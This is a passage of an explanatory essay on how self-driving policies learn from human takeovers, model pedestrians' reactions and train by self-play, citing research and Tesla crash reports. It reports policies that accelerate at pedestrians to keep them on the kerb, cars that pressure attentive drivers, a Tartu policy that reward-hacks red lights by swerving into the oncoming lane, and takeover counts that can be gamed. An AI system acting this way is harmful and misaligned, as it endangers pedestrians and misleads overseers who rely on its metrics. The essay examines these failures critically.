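They tested the method on 100 reconstructed cases in which a pedestrian or cyclist rushes across the road, after training on fewer than 5% of them:

| Training method | Collided | Got through | Got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying the recording | 45% | 55% | 0% |
| Practising from a random moment | 12% | 49% | 39% |
| DRARL | 0% | 82% | 18% |

In a second scenario, where another car cuts in suddenly, DRARL reduced collisions from 42% to 6% compared with replaying the recording. The policy barely improved when the researchers started practice at the takeover itself, because by then it was too late to fix the mistake. The policy in these tests came from CARLA, so the results don't show that the real cars would have improved.

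The evidence for the sorting itself is limited. The method correctly found no cause in 92.5% of 2,400 supposed casual takeovers, which were frames of normal driving that the researchers treated as takeovers. When they counted only road users within 20 m, the rate rose to 99.7%. They also placed rubbish in the car's path in simulation to imitate takeovers caused by perception errors, and the method correctly found no fault with the driving policy in 94.7% of 600 frames. Software that never found a cause would have scored 100% on both tests. Zhou and colleagues give examples of real policy failures that the method caught, but don't report how often it caught them.

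The definition of a cause also leaves out an important kind of mistake. If a car passes too close to a pedestrian who is walking exactly as expected, nothing in the scene is unfamiliar, so the method would class a takeover there as casual and discard the evidence that the policy treats pedestrians badly. The method works best when the problem is a wrong forecast, and it can miss a policy that forecasts people's movements correctly but gives their safety too little weight.

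### Takeovers that come too late

A justified takeover can still teach the policy a bad habit. *DTCCL* (2025), a method for self-driving buses, treats each takeover as a valuable example of a human driver choosing differently from the policy. But people often react late, so a policy that copies them may learn to brake late too.

In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this with data from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. The driving policy is part of a large neural network that first learned by imitating expert drivers. Ten times a second, the policy proposes 32 paths for the next six seconds and picks one. A person supervises each car and takes over when necessary, and the car saves the 30 seconds before and after each takeover. After removing faulty recordings, the team had 11,162 takeovers.

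Ren and colleagues shifted each human correction earlier by between half a second and 2.5 seconds, to show what the supervisor might have done with faster reactions. They also made random variations of the network's own plans, in case the takeover had been unnecessary. They trained a second network to score all these paths, giving higher scores to paths close to those of good drivers and scoring the path that had led to a takeover below the alternatives. For the six seconds before each takeover, the team replaced the recorded path with the best alternative if the alternative scored clearly higher, which happened in about a third of cases. They then retrained the planning part of the driving network to copy the resulting paths.

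The researchers tested the retrained network on 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from other takeover recordings. A drive succeeded if the network produced a valid path and the car hit nothing. The original network succeeded in 70.87% of scenes, a version that simply copied the takeover recordings in 75.30%, and the retrained network in 81.60%. In one scene, a pedestrian enters the car's path. The original network braked at only about 2.5 m/s² and hit the pedestrian, while the retrained network braked earlier and harder, at about 3.8 m/s², and slowed almost to a standstill.

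The improvement is substantial, but the test couldn't show how pedestrians would respond to earlier braking, because other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the car did. The retrained network also still failed in almost half of the scenes where it had to get around an obstacle with traffic coming the other way.

As in DRARL, the policy doesn't lose reward when someone takes over. It copies paths, and the scores only determine which paths it copies. Ren and colleagues also tried training the network to maximise the scores directly, which is closer to reinforcement learning, and that version succeeded in 77.34% of scenes. They suggest that it may have started producing kinds of paths that the scoring network hadn't learned to judge, which would make the scores unreliable.

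Three other recent methods use simulation. TakeAD learns from takeovers by an automated expert in a simulator, and CoReVLA learns from takeovers by people using a simulator. World Engine uses recordings from real cars to generate dangerous encounters for training, and its developers report improvements in road tests.

### Supervised cars on public roads

Many of the people who supervise learned driving software today are ordinary car owners. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the owner sits in the driver's seat and remains fully responsible for driving.

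When Tesla's robotaxi service started in Austin in June 2025, each car had an observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without supervision by August 2026. In the San Francisco Bay Area, every car still had a safety driver that autumn because California requires one, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*. Tesla told investors that owners might be able to use FSD without supervision in the second quarter of 2027, but only where its robotaxis already operate.

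#### Warnings that leave no time to react

A supervisor can help only if they have time to notice a problem and act. In 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating how Tesla's FSD handles sun glare, fog and dust. The investigation followed a pedestrian's death in a collision with a 2021 Model Y that had FSD engaged, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. It now covers more than 3.2 million vehicles.

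FSD is supposed to detect when its cameras' visibility is poor and warn the driver to take over. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes nine incidents, including the pedestrian's death, in which it failed to do so in time. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until just before impact. Tesla later updated the warning system, but the update would have made a difference in only three of the nine incidents.

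These findings suggest mainly a perception problem, which a larger collision penalty can't fix. Tesla switched to a learned driving policy in the year the investigation began, so it's unclear whether hand-written code or a neural network was driving when the pedestrian died. Neither possibility suggests that the car had learned to treat pedestrians as threats.

#### A supervisor who pressed the accelerator

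In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver had engaged FSD, but the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

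The driver told police that he had passed out, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. That doesn't necessarily contradict the vehicle data, because someone who loses consciousness can press a pedal. The Next Web writes that the NTSB blamed the driver rather than FSD, but the NTSB's report says investigators hadn't yet determined the probable cause.

The crash shows why it's risky to assume that the human is right whenever human and software disagree. The driver's override determined the car's speed, so training the software to copy the driver would have taught it a fatal mistake. A developer would need to remove such cases before using the data.

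#### What crash reports leave out

We know less about the supervisor's role in other fatal crashes because much of the record is secret. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Tesla that crossed the central strip of a New Jersey highway and killed a man. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identifies three more deaths in federal filings. In both reports, "engaged" can refer to either of two products, Autopilot or FSD, and Tesla's data is partly redacted. Knowing that one of them was on doesn't tell us whether the software caused the crash or whether the driver was paying attention. A test driver's inattention did contribute to the 2018 crash in which an Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe.

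Associated Press' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) reports that NHTSA had opened 46 special investigations over about a decade into crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance or self-driving technology. More than a dozen of those crashes were fatal. A separate investigation covers 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws. Neither count measures how far the cars drove without trouble or how often a supervisor prevented a crash. NHTSA also suspects that limits in Tesla's data have left some low-visibility crashes unreported.

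Tesla's robotaxis had 14 reported crashes in Austin by early 2026, two of them with minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. The total had reached 17 by mid-May, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Robotaxi Rear-Ended While Stopped at Stop Sign, NHTSA Filing Shows*. These totals include very different events. In the crash in that headline, a pickup truck drove into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign. In at least two others, a remote human operator was driving instead of the software, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In one of these, the safety monitor in the car had asked for help, and the remote operator drove up a kerb and into a metal fence.

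### Why takeover counts are a poor measure of safety

Developers and regulators often use the distance between takeovers to judge how well a car drives. This distance is easy to measure and reveals large differences. Wayve's random policy needed 34 takeovers over 250 m, while its best policy needed none. The measure becomes much less useful once a car drives well enough that the reasons for takeovers vary.

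Many takeovers have little to do with danger. In the recordings that Ren and colleagues collected, 35.8% involved navigation, such as a car that failed to follow its route, and only 22.3% involved avoiding obstacles. Counting takeovers gives a missed turn the same weight as a near miss with a pedestrian, so a company could lower its count by fixing navigation without making its cars any less likely to hit someone.

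The number of takeovers also depends on how attentive the supervisor is, and a supervisor who falls asleep records none. Suppose a fleet makes 100 dangerous mistakes in a year and its supervisors catch 95 of them. The next year the software makes only 80, but the supervisors have come to trust it and catch only 60. Takeovers fall from 95 to 60, while uncaught mistakes rise from 5 to 20.

The number of takeovers also depends on driving conditions. A car that avoids busy crosswalks will need fewer takeovers than an equally good car that doesn't. If developers reward a policy for avoiding takeovers, it may learn to choose easier situations, a problem Kendall and colleagues foresaw with right turns.

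Takeovers are rare when the car drives well, which also limits their use for training. Zhou and colleagues cite an average of one takeover every 47,000 km in the US. At that rate, a fleet would have to drive more than 500 million km to collect as many takeovers as Ren and colleagues used. Kendall and colleagues had already warned that their training signal would weaken as the car improved.

Developers can learn more from takeovers if they record why each one happened and reconstruct what the car would have done without it. They also need to look for dangerous moments when nobody took over, such as close passes and late braking near pedestrians. That is the only option for cars like Tesla's two-seat Cybercab, which has no controls that would let a passenger take over the driving. The Cybercab opened to the public in Dallas in November 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without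 steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas*.

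## Cars that plan around how people will react

Zhou and colleagues traced one takeover to a pedestrian who sped up when their prediction network had predicted she would give way. Other researchers deliberately design cars to predict how people will react, so that the cars can make use of those reactions. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) argued that cars are defensive and hard to understand when they predict where other drivers will go and then stay out of their way. Their car plans using a model of how a nearby driver will respond to each action it might take.

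The software learns only this model from data. The researchers wrote the car's own reward function by hand, and a planner recalculates the car's actions at every step, without reinforcement learning. All the tests took place in a simple driving simulator.

### Inferring what a driver wants

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, her doctoral thesis, explains how the team applied it to driving recorded in the simulator. They assumed that a driver's reward at each moment has the form

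r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

where each f measures something about the scene, such as her speed or her closeness to another car, and each w is how much she cares about it. They also assumed that people usually, but not always, do what is best for them. If R is the total reward from a sequence of actions, the probability that she chooses that sequence is proportional to e^R. The software picks the weights that make the recorded driving most probable.

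For example, suppose a driver can either brake, which loses her one unit of speed, or carry on, which brings her one unit too close to another car. If closeness matters three times as much to her as speed, braking scores −1 and carrying on scores −3, so she brakes with a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. If speed matters three times as much as closeness, the probability is 12%. Braking is therefore about seven times as likely under the first set of weights, so a recording of her braking is evidence for that set.

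The weights describe what drivers do, but not why they do it. A driver who brakes out of courtesy gets the same weights as one who brakes out of fear if they brake at the same moments.

### Counting on the response

For each possible plan, the software calculates which response would give the driver the most reward. It then picks the plan with the best outcome for the car given that response, carries out the first step, and plans again. The model assumes that she can foresee what the car will do over the next few moments and adapts to it, without trying to influence the car in return. Sadigh accepts that this wouldn't work in adversarial situations.

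To improve a plan, the planner calculates how a small change in the car's actions would change the car's reward:

dR_car/du_car = ∂R_car/∂u_car + (∂R_car/∂u_driver) × (du_driver/du_car)

Here u stands for the actions of the car or the driver. The first term is the direct effect of the change. The second is what the car gains or loses because the driver acts differently. If the car treats the driver as an obstacle on a fixed path, the second term is zero.

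The second term can make a car less timid. Suppose the car wants to move into the next lane, where a driver is 15 m behind and going 3 m/s faster. Under a fixed-path forecast, she would hit the car in five seconds, so the car waits and merges behind her. If the model predicts that she will brake at 1 m/s², she gets only 4.5 m closer before their speeds match, and the car can merge ahead of her with more than 10 m to spare. Sadigh and colleagues illustrate the same contrast on a project poster. A car that merges ahead relies partly on the other driver to avoid a collision.

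The same term also rewards pushing. In a simplified example, let m be how far the car noses into the driver's lane and b how much she brakes. She loses ½b² for braking and ½k(m − b)² for being too close, where k is how much she minds closeness. Her best response is

b = km/(1 + k)

If k is 9, she brakes by 0.9 units for every unit the car moves over, and if k is 1, by 0.5 units. If she hasn't noticed the car, k is effectively 0 and she doesn't brake. The car therefore gains the most by pressuring the drivers who most want to avoid a crash.

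### What the simulated cars did

Sadigh and her colleagues compared two versions of an autonomous car. The first had a reward for driving fast and avoiding collisions. The second had an extra reward for a particular effect on the human driver, such as making her slow down, but no instructions for how to achieve it. To slow her down, it merged in front of her. To make her change lanes, it straddled two lanes so that she moved into the third. At a junction where it and the driver had both stopped, it backed up slightly, and she went first.

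They then tried the planner on ten licensed drivers, who used a steering wheel and pedals in the simulator. The drivers slowed down, moved over or went first significantly more when the car had a reward for making them do so. Their responses were in the intended direction but didn't exactly match the model's predictions.

The user study shows that the car could influence people when the researchers rewarded it for doing so. It is weaker evidence about a car rewarded only for finishing its trip, but the 2016 paper does report that the planned behaviours included merging in front of a person so that the car reached its own goal faster. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) also found that a car using the reaction model was more efficient than one that treated the person as a moving obstacle. Both results fit the formula, because a car rewarded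 for arriving sooner gains from any reaction that clears its path.

### Testing whether a driver is paying attention

A single set of weights can't describe every driver, and merging in front of someone who is looking at her phone is dangerous. Sadigh's thesis therefore has the car find out what kind of driver it is dealing with. The software keeps a probability that she is attentive, and the car earns extra reward for reducing its uncertainty:

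reward = r_car + λ × (uncertainty before − uncertainty after)

where λ sets how much the information is worth. This led the car to nose into a driver's lane, brake in front of her or creep into a junction, because attentive and distracted people respond differently to such moves.

In a test, eight people aged 21 to 26 drove with full attention on some drives and played a game on a phone during others. The car that probed the drivers identified whether they were attentive more accurately than one that only watched. Averaged over both cars, the software gave attentive drivers a 66% probability of being attentive and distracted drivers a 34% probability, so it was often far from certain. When the driver was distracted, the probing car returned to its lane, braked less, or backed up at the junction to make room.

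That is reassuring, but the car had to create a small hazard to learn whether to avoid creating a bigger one. Sadigh reports that the car's reward function, which weighed safety against reaching a goal, sometimes led it dangerously close to the human's car and even into collisions.

A car can also probe gently. When the car was unsure whether a driver wanted to merge, it slowed down and moved away from her to see whether she would take the space. She finished merging sooner than she did with a car that only watched, even though the probing car was not rewarded for helping her.

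### An angle between selfish and altruistic

Luca Crosato and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a car and a pedestrian in *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation*. Social value orientation is a measure from social psychology of how much someone values other people's welfare compared with their own. It takes the form of an angle φ, which here sets the mix of two rewards:

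r = cos φ × r_car + sin φ × r_pedestrian

At 0° only the car's reward counts, and at 90° only the pedestrian's does. The car's reward includes 40 points for reaching the end of the road, a deduction of 100 for a collision, and a term that encourages speed. The pedestrian's reward gives points in proportion to her crossing speed, if she wants to cross and does so in front of the car. These points shrink towards zero as the car gets closer, because a car that stops right beside someone may make her feel unsafe.

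This is an attempt to include a pedestrian's comfort in the reward, which the ten functions that Knox and colleagues studied mostly left out. But the collision penalty belongs to the car's part of the formula, so it shrinks as the angle becomes more altruistic, from 100 points at 0° to 77 at 40° and 17 at 80°. At 90° it would vanish, and a "fully altruistic" car that hit a pedestrian would lose only the points for the rest of her crossing. The comfort term also earns the car about the same over the whole crossing whether she walks calmly or runs in fright.

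#### How the pedestrian decides

The simulated pedestrian's motivation to cross is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how much time she would have to spare and on whether the car is speeding up or slowing down. The car's influence on her can be calculated from the published settings. For example, a car might be 30 m away and travelling at 10 m/s, with the pedestrian at the kerb on its side of the road. If the car brakes for one second as hard as the policy allows, her motivation then moves towards 0.96. If it holds its speed, her motivation moves towards 0.30, about the level below which she stops trying to cross. If it accelerates as hard as it can, her motivation moves towards 0.03.

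The policies therefore learned that accelerating at the pedestrian keeps her on the pavement. When Crosato and colleagues trained only with this cautious pedestrian, every policy became aggressive, even at angles close to 90°. She gave way so readily that the car rarely discovered it could earn points by braking. The researchers fixed this by training first with a reckless pedestrian who always crossed, then switching to the cautious one halfway through. Training with simulated pedestrians who readily give way can thus make a car drive aggressively, because nothing goes wrong when it doesn't slow down.

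#### Results

The team trained policies at 0°, 20°, 40°, 60° and 80° with each of two learning algorithms. In the published example drives, the 0° car accelerated to stop the pedestrian from crossing, while the 80° car slowed early to let her go first. The average closest distance between car and pedestrian grew with the angle.

None of the policies hit anyone in two sets of 1,000 test drives, one with the usual pedestrian and one with a pedestrian who crossed without regard to the car. Zero collisions in 1,000 drives is compatible with a true collision rate of about one in 330, which would be far too high for a real street. The tests also used a straight road and a single pedestrian whose position was always available to the car.

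The 0° car did stop for the pedestrian who ignored it. Crosato and colleagues describe it as "capable of distinguishing exploitable pedestrian behaviours from hazardous ones". It pressured people who would give way and braked for those who wouldn't. A collision count doesn't measure this kind of driving, because a person who steps back isn't hit.

### The game at an unmarked crossing

The economist's game of chicken describes the same conflict from both sides. UC Santa Cruz quotes its researcher Adam Millard-Ball as writing that pedestrians "routinely play the game of chicken" when they cross a street. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the car's payoff and the second is the pedestrian's. The numbers are invented. Whoever waits loses one point, and in a collision the pedestrian loses ten times as many points as the car.

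| | She waits | She steps out |
|---|---|---|
| Car yields | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| Car drives on | 0, −1 | −100, −1,000 |

If she knows that the car always yields, only the top row matters, and she does better by stepping out every time. If the car drives on with probability q, she loses 1,000q points on average by stepping out and 1 point by waiting, so she should wait if q is above one in a thousand. The threshold is this low because she would lose so much in a collision. If she would lose only 100 points, the car would have to drive on in more than one encounter in a hundred to deter her.

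Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, imagined the outcome in the top row becoming common across whole cities, with Manhattan and San Francisco gridlocked by 2050. His model suggests that cautious cars would let pedestrians act with impunity, as some people already do when they stop robotaxis by standing in front of them. He suggests this might discourage people from adopting self-driving cars, but could also help cities shift towards neighbourhoods built around walking.

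*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models how the game unfolds over time. The car and the pedestrian approach the same point on a grid, and at each turn both choose simultaneously whether to move one square or two. The best choice at every position is calculated by working backwards from the possible endings. When the two can communicate only through their positions, the best strategy for both includes a small probability of a collision. A follow-up review, *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022), adds that the side with more to lose from a crash gives way more often.

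Camara and Fox conclude that, to make progress, a car may need to maintain "a credible threat of actually hitting" pedestrians, or of doing them some smaller harm. They also call deliberate collisions undesirable and unethical.

This conclusion depends on the model's simplifications. The car can't steer, signal or use a traffic light, all pedestrians have the same preferences, and nobody can punish a pedestrian who holds up traffic for fun. Fox and colleagues themselves suggested that other kinds of signalling could make collisions less likely.

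### How much people fear a collision

To use the model on real people, Camara, Fox and their colleagues had to estimate how much time someone would give up to avoid a crash. They tracked pairs of volunteers who walked towards each other in a laboratory and had to negotiate who went first. The volunteers behaved as if avoiding a collision was worth about three seconds of delay. On a road, that would mean a pedestrian would rather be hit than wait four seconds for a car. The researchers attributed the result to the setting, since bumping into another volunteer did no harm and people treated the task as a competition.

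In virtual reality, with a simulated car, the estimate went to the other extreme, with participants behaving as if avoiding a collision was worth an almost unlimited amount of time. If real pedestrians behave this way, even a tiny doubt about whether a car will stop keeps them on the kerb, and the car doesn't need to increase that doubt. People would then exploit cautious cars only after learning that the cars always stop. Camara and Fox cite a questionnaire and an analysis of video recordings which suggest that pedestrians may do so, but this evidence doesn't show that they do it often enough to bring traffic to a halt.

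In the virtual-reality work, the researchers also adjusted the car's behaviour step by step to suit the people crossing, who preferred a car that made its decisions quickly. This fits the early slowdown of Crosato's 80° car, since a pedestrian can use a car's decision to yield only if she sees it in time.

#### Personal space as protection or penalty

Camara and Fox also tried to define when a pedestrian has to trust a car. In what they call the trust zone, the car can still stop but the pedestrian can no longer get out of its way. For example, a 2 m wide car travelling at 5 m/s, with the same half-second delay and 4 m/s² braking as in the kerb example, needs 5.6 m to stop. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s takes 1.4 seconds to cross the car's width, and in that time the car travels 7.1 m. If she is between 5.6 m and 7.1 m ahead of the car, her safety depends entirely on the car braking.

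A designer could use this calculation to make people feel safer, by having the car slow down before anyone has to rely on it. Camara and Fox propose a different use, in which the car could make over-assertive pedestrians uncomfortable by entering their personal space. This penalty would be milder than a collision and happen more often. They also mention horns and jets of water as options under debate.

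Making people uncomfortable is better than injuring them, but driving close to them is a risky way to do it because it reduces the distance that protects them if they stumble or the car misjudges its speed. A horn can make them uncomfortable without reducing that distance.

### Ordinary influence and intimidation

Nobody can drive in heavy traffic without influencing other people. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, an overview of the Sadigh group's work, gives the example of a driver who edges into the next lane to make the cars there slow down. A driver who won't do this may never get in. Crosato and colleagues add that an overcautious car can be hard for others to predict, which may cause accidents.

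A car's influence can also benefit the driver it affects, or traffic as a whole. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a simulated car brakes in front of a driver who wants to go faster, timing it so that she can move into the widest gap in the next lane. In *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018), the goal is to fit more traffic on the road, but the paper includes the caveat that a car optimising its own reward "can implicitly manipulate" human drivers. Drivers in both cases may well arrive sooner, although they haven't agreed to be influenced.

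*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warns that game-theoretic planning is starting to make cars more aggressive. Anca Dragan wrote it with Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka two years after she co-wrote the original planning paper. It proposes building courtesy into the car's planning and finds that courtesy also helps explain how people drive. If so, a car that copies people's assertiveness but not their courtesy has learned only part of how they drive.

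Camara and Fox set out the legal objection. Engineers have a professional duty to make their systems safe for the public, and there is almost no precedent for a machine designed to deliberately harm people, even when this benefits others. A court might treat a programmed collision as premeditated. They say the legal status of milder penalties is unclear.

One test for intimidation is whether a manoeuvre would still work if everybody knew that the car would stop in time. Slowing early to let someone cross and backing up at a junction would both still work. Accelerating towards a pedestrian wouldn't, because she stays on the kerb only for fear that the car will hit her. By this test, the 0° car saves time by intimidating people, even though it never hit anyone in the simulator.

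Edging into a lane is harder to classify. A human driver who does it usually intends to pull back if nobody makes room, and Sadigh's car also pulls back from distracted drivers. But once attentive drivers notice that the car always pulls back, they have less reason to brake for it, and its designers have to choose between a slower car and one that pulls back less often.

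## Driving learned by self-play, with and without human examples

Crosato and colleagues had to write a model of how a pedestrian decides before their car could learn to respond to pedestrians. Self-play avoids most of this work because copies of the policy control the other road users. At first they all drive at random and crash constantly. As the policy improves, the other road users do too, so the practice gets harder without anyone designing new training scenarios.

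The drawback of self-play is that the policy learns how its copies behave, and they may behave nothing like people. The copies can settle on habits that work well among themselves but would surprise someone at a real crosswalk.

### Gigaflow

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained a driving policy in a simulator called Gigaflow, using no recordings of human drivers. The policy drove 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors.

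Each simulated world holds up to 150 road users, and one neural network controls all of them, including the trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. Road users earn points for reaching goals and keeping to their lanes, and lose points for collisions, red lights, stop signs and harsh manoeuvres. The weights of these rewards and penalties vary at random from one road user to the next. The network receives the weights of the road user it is controlling, so it learns a range of driving styles. Some road users drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against traffic. The network can't see the weights of the other road users, so it has to allow for recklessness in any of them.

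The trained policy beat the best previous systems on three driving benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, even though each of those systems was built or trained for a single benchmark. In simulation it averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. For comparison, *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives about 800,000 km per police-reported crash for drivers in the United States. But Gigaflow's figure comes from a test in which the other road users were copies of the policy.

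The benchmarks used other kinds of traffic, and the researchers examined the collisions that occurred in them. In Waymax they found 187 in 44,097 scenes, but judged only five both avoidable and the policy's fault. In nuPlan they found 15 in 1,118 scenes and blamed the policy for none. In four of these 15, a simulated pedestrian who couldn't react walked into the car while the car was stopped or swerving. In CARLA, a fifth of the recorded infractions involved pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road.

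Cusumano-Towner and colleagues argue that a policy could prevent the CARLA collisions only by overfitting to that type of scene. It would be unfair to blame a stationary car when someone walks into it. The argument is weaker when people dart into the road, because real children also do this without looking, and a driver can lower the risk by slowing down wherever people stand close to traffic.

### An attempt to reproduce it in Tartu

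Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to build a similar system at the University of Tartu in Estonia, and eventually want to use it in a real car there. They trained in a fast simulator called PufferDrive, on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. Their two networks were each about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. The one they studied most closely was trained on 57 years of simulated driving, less than 1% of Gigaflow's total.

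It drove much worse than Gigaflow overall. On one set of CARLA routes it had a driving score of 29, compared with Gigaflow's 93, and it often ran red lights and stop signs. Its collision record was much closer to Gigaflow's. Across three sets of routes it had 15 collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian, who had appeared on the road just in front of the car.

#### Pedestrians who never react

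In the Tartu simulator, copies of the policy drove the vehicles, while pedestrians followed paths that the software had computed in advance. The pedestrians crossed the road at crosswalks and elsewhere, and never stopped, hurried or stepped back in response to a car. This kind of training favours the fixed-path model of people.

The policy's input also doesn't identify which objects are people, because the perception software on the team's real car doesn't distinguish pedestrians from vehicles. For each of up to 63 nearby objects, the policy receives only position, size, direction and speed. It can still infer a good deal from size and speed. Someone walking across the road appears as a small, slow object, but the woman at the kerb appears only as a small object that isn't moving.

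The reward function has no term for giving way to pedestrians. It penalises a collision with "another vehicle", but the paper doesn't specify whether hitting a pedestrian counts. It may count, because the policy goes around pedestrians and would be unlikely to learn to do so if hitting them carried no penalty. But some simulated vehicles are as small as bicycles, so the policy could also have learned to avoid small objects from those.

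#### What a collision costs

The penalty for a vehicle collision is

C × (1 + 0.1v)

where v is the car's speed in metres per second and C is a number between 0 and 1, which the simulator picks at random for each car during training. For the tests, Sisask and colleagues set C to 1. A collision at 10 m/s (36 km/h) then costs 2 points. The car earns 0.25 points for each waypoint on its route, so the collision costs as much as eight waypoints earn. Waypoints are about five seconds apart at the speed limit, which makes this the equivalent of 40 seconds of driving.

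At this setting a collision also ends the drive, so the car loses any points it would have earned afterwards. Routes have up to eight waypoints, so a car that crashes before the first one can lose another 2 points this way.

Hard braking is also penalised. At the test settings, the car loses 0.01 points for every tenth of a second in which its acceleration or braking exceeds 3 m/s². Braking at the maximum of 4 m/s² stops a car from 10 m/s in 2.5 seconds and loses it 0.25 points, as much as a waypoint is worth. If the penalty for hitting a pedestrian is the same as for hitting a vehicle, between 2 and 4 points in all, an emergency stop scores better than driving on only when the risk of hitting the pedestrian is above roughly 6 to 12%, even before counting the delay. Braking at 2.67 m/s², the next setting down, avoids the comfort penalty, so a policy that brakes early scores better.

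For a car with a C of 0.1, a collision at 10 m/s subtracts only 0.2 points, less than a waypoint earns, and the drive continues. The simulator includes such careless drivers so that the others learn to cope with them, but this only partly works. Cars with a C below 0.1 were involved in 49% of the collisions late in training, although only about 19% of all possible pairs of cars include one. How careful the other car was made little difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that a driver has limited ability to avoid collisions without the other driver's cooperation.

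#### Stopping, passing behind and passing in front

To see how the policy treats people at crosswalks, the team set up 64 scenes on the Tartu map with a pedestrian waiting at the side of the road. The car stopped to let her cross in 39% of them. They then ran the same scenes with the pedestrian walking across on a fixed path:

| What the car did | Share of scenes |
|---|---|
| Stopped before the crosswalk | 14% |
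| Drove across behind the pedestrian | 71% |
| Drove across in front of the pedestrian | 15% |

Sisask and colleagues combine the first two rows and report that the car yielded in 85% of these scenes. In both rows, the pedestrian goes first and doesn't have to wait or change course. If yielding means letting the other person go first, a car that passes behind her has yielded.

The pedestrian might see it differently, because the car keeps coming towards a spot she hasn't yet left. Suppose a car travels at 8 m/s and reaches the crosswalk half a second after she has walked out of its path at 1.4 m/s. It misses her by 0.7 m. A second before it arrives, she is still 0.7 m inside its path and the car is 8 m away. With the half-second delay and 4 m/s² braking from the kerb example, it would need 12 m to stop, so it can no longer stop before reaching her. Unless it swerves, it will probably hit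 her if she stumbles or turns back for something she has dropped.

These distances are invented, and Sisask and colleagues don't report how close their car came to anyone. But nothing in its training would have discouraged close passes. The simulated pedestrians never stumbled or turned back, so passing just behind them was safe and faster than stopping.

Fixed paths may also explain why the car stopped more often for people waiting than for people walking. The policy can time its pass behind someone who walks at a steady speed, but not behind someone at the kerb who might set off at any moment.

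The team lists the policy's inconsistent behaviour at crosswalks as one obstacle to using it in real traffic, and suggests a penalty for driving past a pedestrian who is waiting to cross. The simulator could apply this easily because its data identify which objects are pedestrians. The policy would still have to recognise them from their size and movement, so on a real pavement it might also stop for litter bins.

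The tests also gave the policy perfect information about its surroundings. Sisask and colleagues say that future training has to include hidden objects and detection errors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains policies on simulated camera images instead of lists of objects. It reports that the driving transfers to real-world observations after some adaptation of the perception part.

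#### A rule of priority that ignores the signs

The policy also developed its own way of deciding who goes first at junctions. The team built 63 scenes in which two cars, both driven by the policy, would collide if neither changed speed. One car was on a main road and the other was on a side road with a give-way line. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road.

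When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one scene. The cars seem to have settled who went first in some other way, perhaps by their positions and speeds. This works as long as both cars use the same method. But a person driving on the main road would expect to go first, and so would a pedestrian who steps onto a crosswalk because the approaching car has a stop line.

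#### Getting round a red light

The policy learned a way to run red lights. The simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and the car loses points for crossing the line while it is red. The line doesn't extend across the oncoming lane. In some CARLA tests, the car steered into the oncoming lane, went round the end of the line and drove through the red light.

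This is reward hacking, because the car avoided the penalty without obeying the light. Sisask and colleagues estimate that it accounts for around 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected. Most of the others happened because CARLA's rules are stricter than the training simulator's for cars already entering the junction when the light changes. Gigaflow ran very few red lights, even though its developers had modelled lights and penalties in much the same way, as far as the Tartu team could tell.

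This manoeuvre is worse for pedestrians than ordinary red-light running, because a pedestrian crossing on green meets the car on the wrong side of the road, where she has less reason to look for it. The proposed fix is an extra penalty for driving through a junction on red, in any lane. That would close this loophole, but someone first had to find it by watching recordings of the car.

### Safe among copies, less safe among others

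*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* notes that self-play has succeeded mostly in variants of zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In a two-player zero-sum game like chess, a perfect strategy is safe against any opponent, and an unexpected move usually helps the player who faces it. Driving is different because both sides lose in a crash and both gain from agreeing on who goes first.

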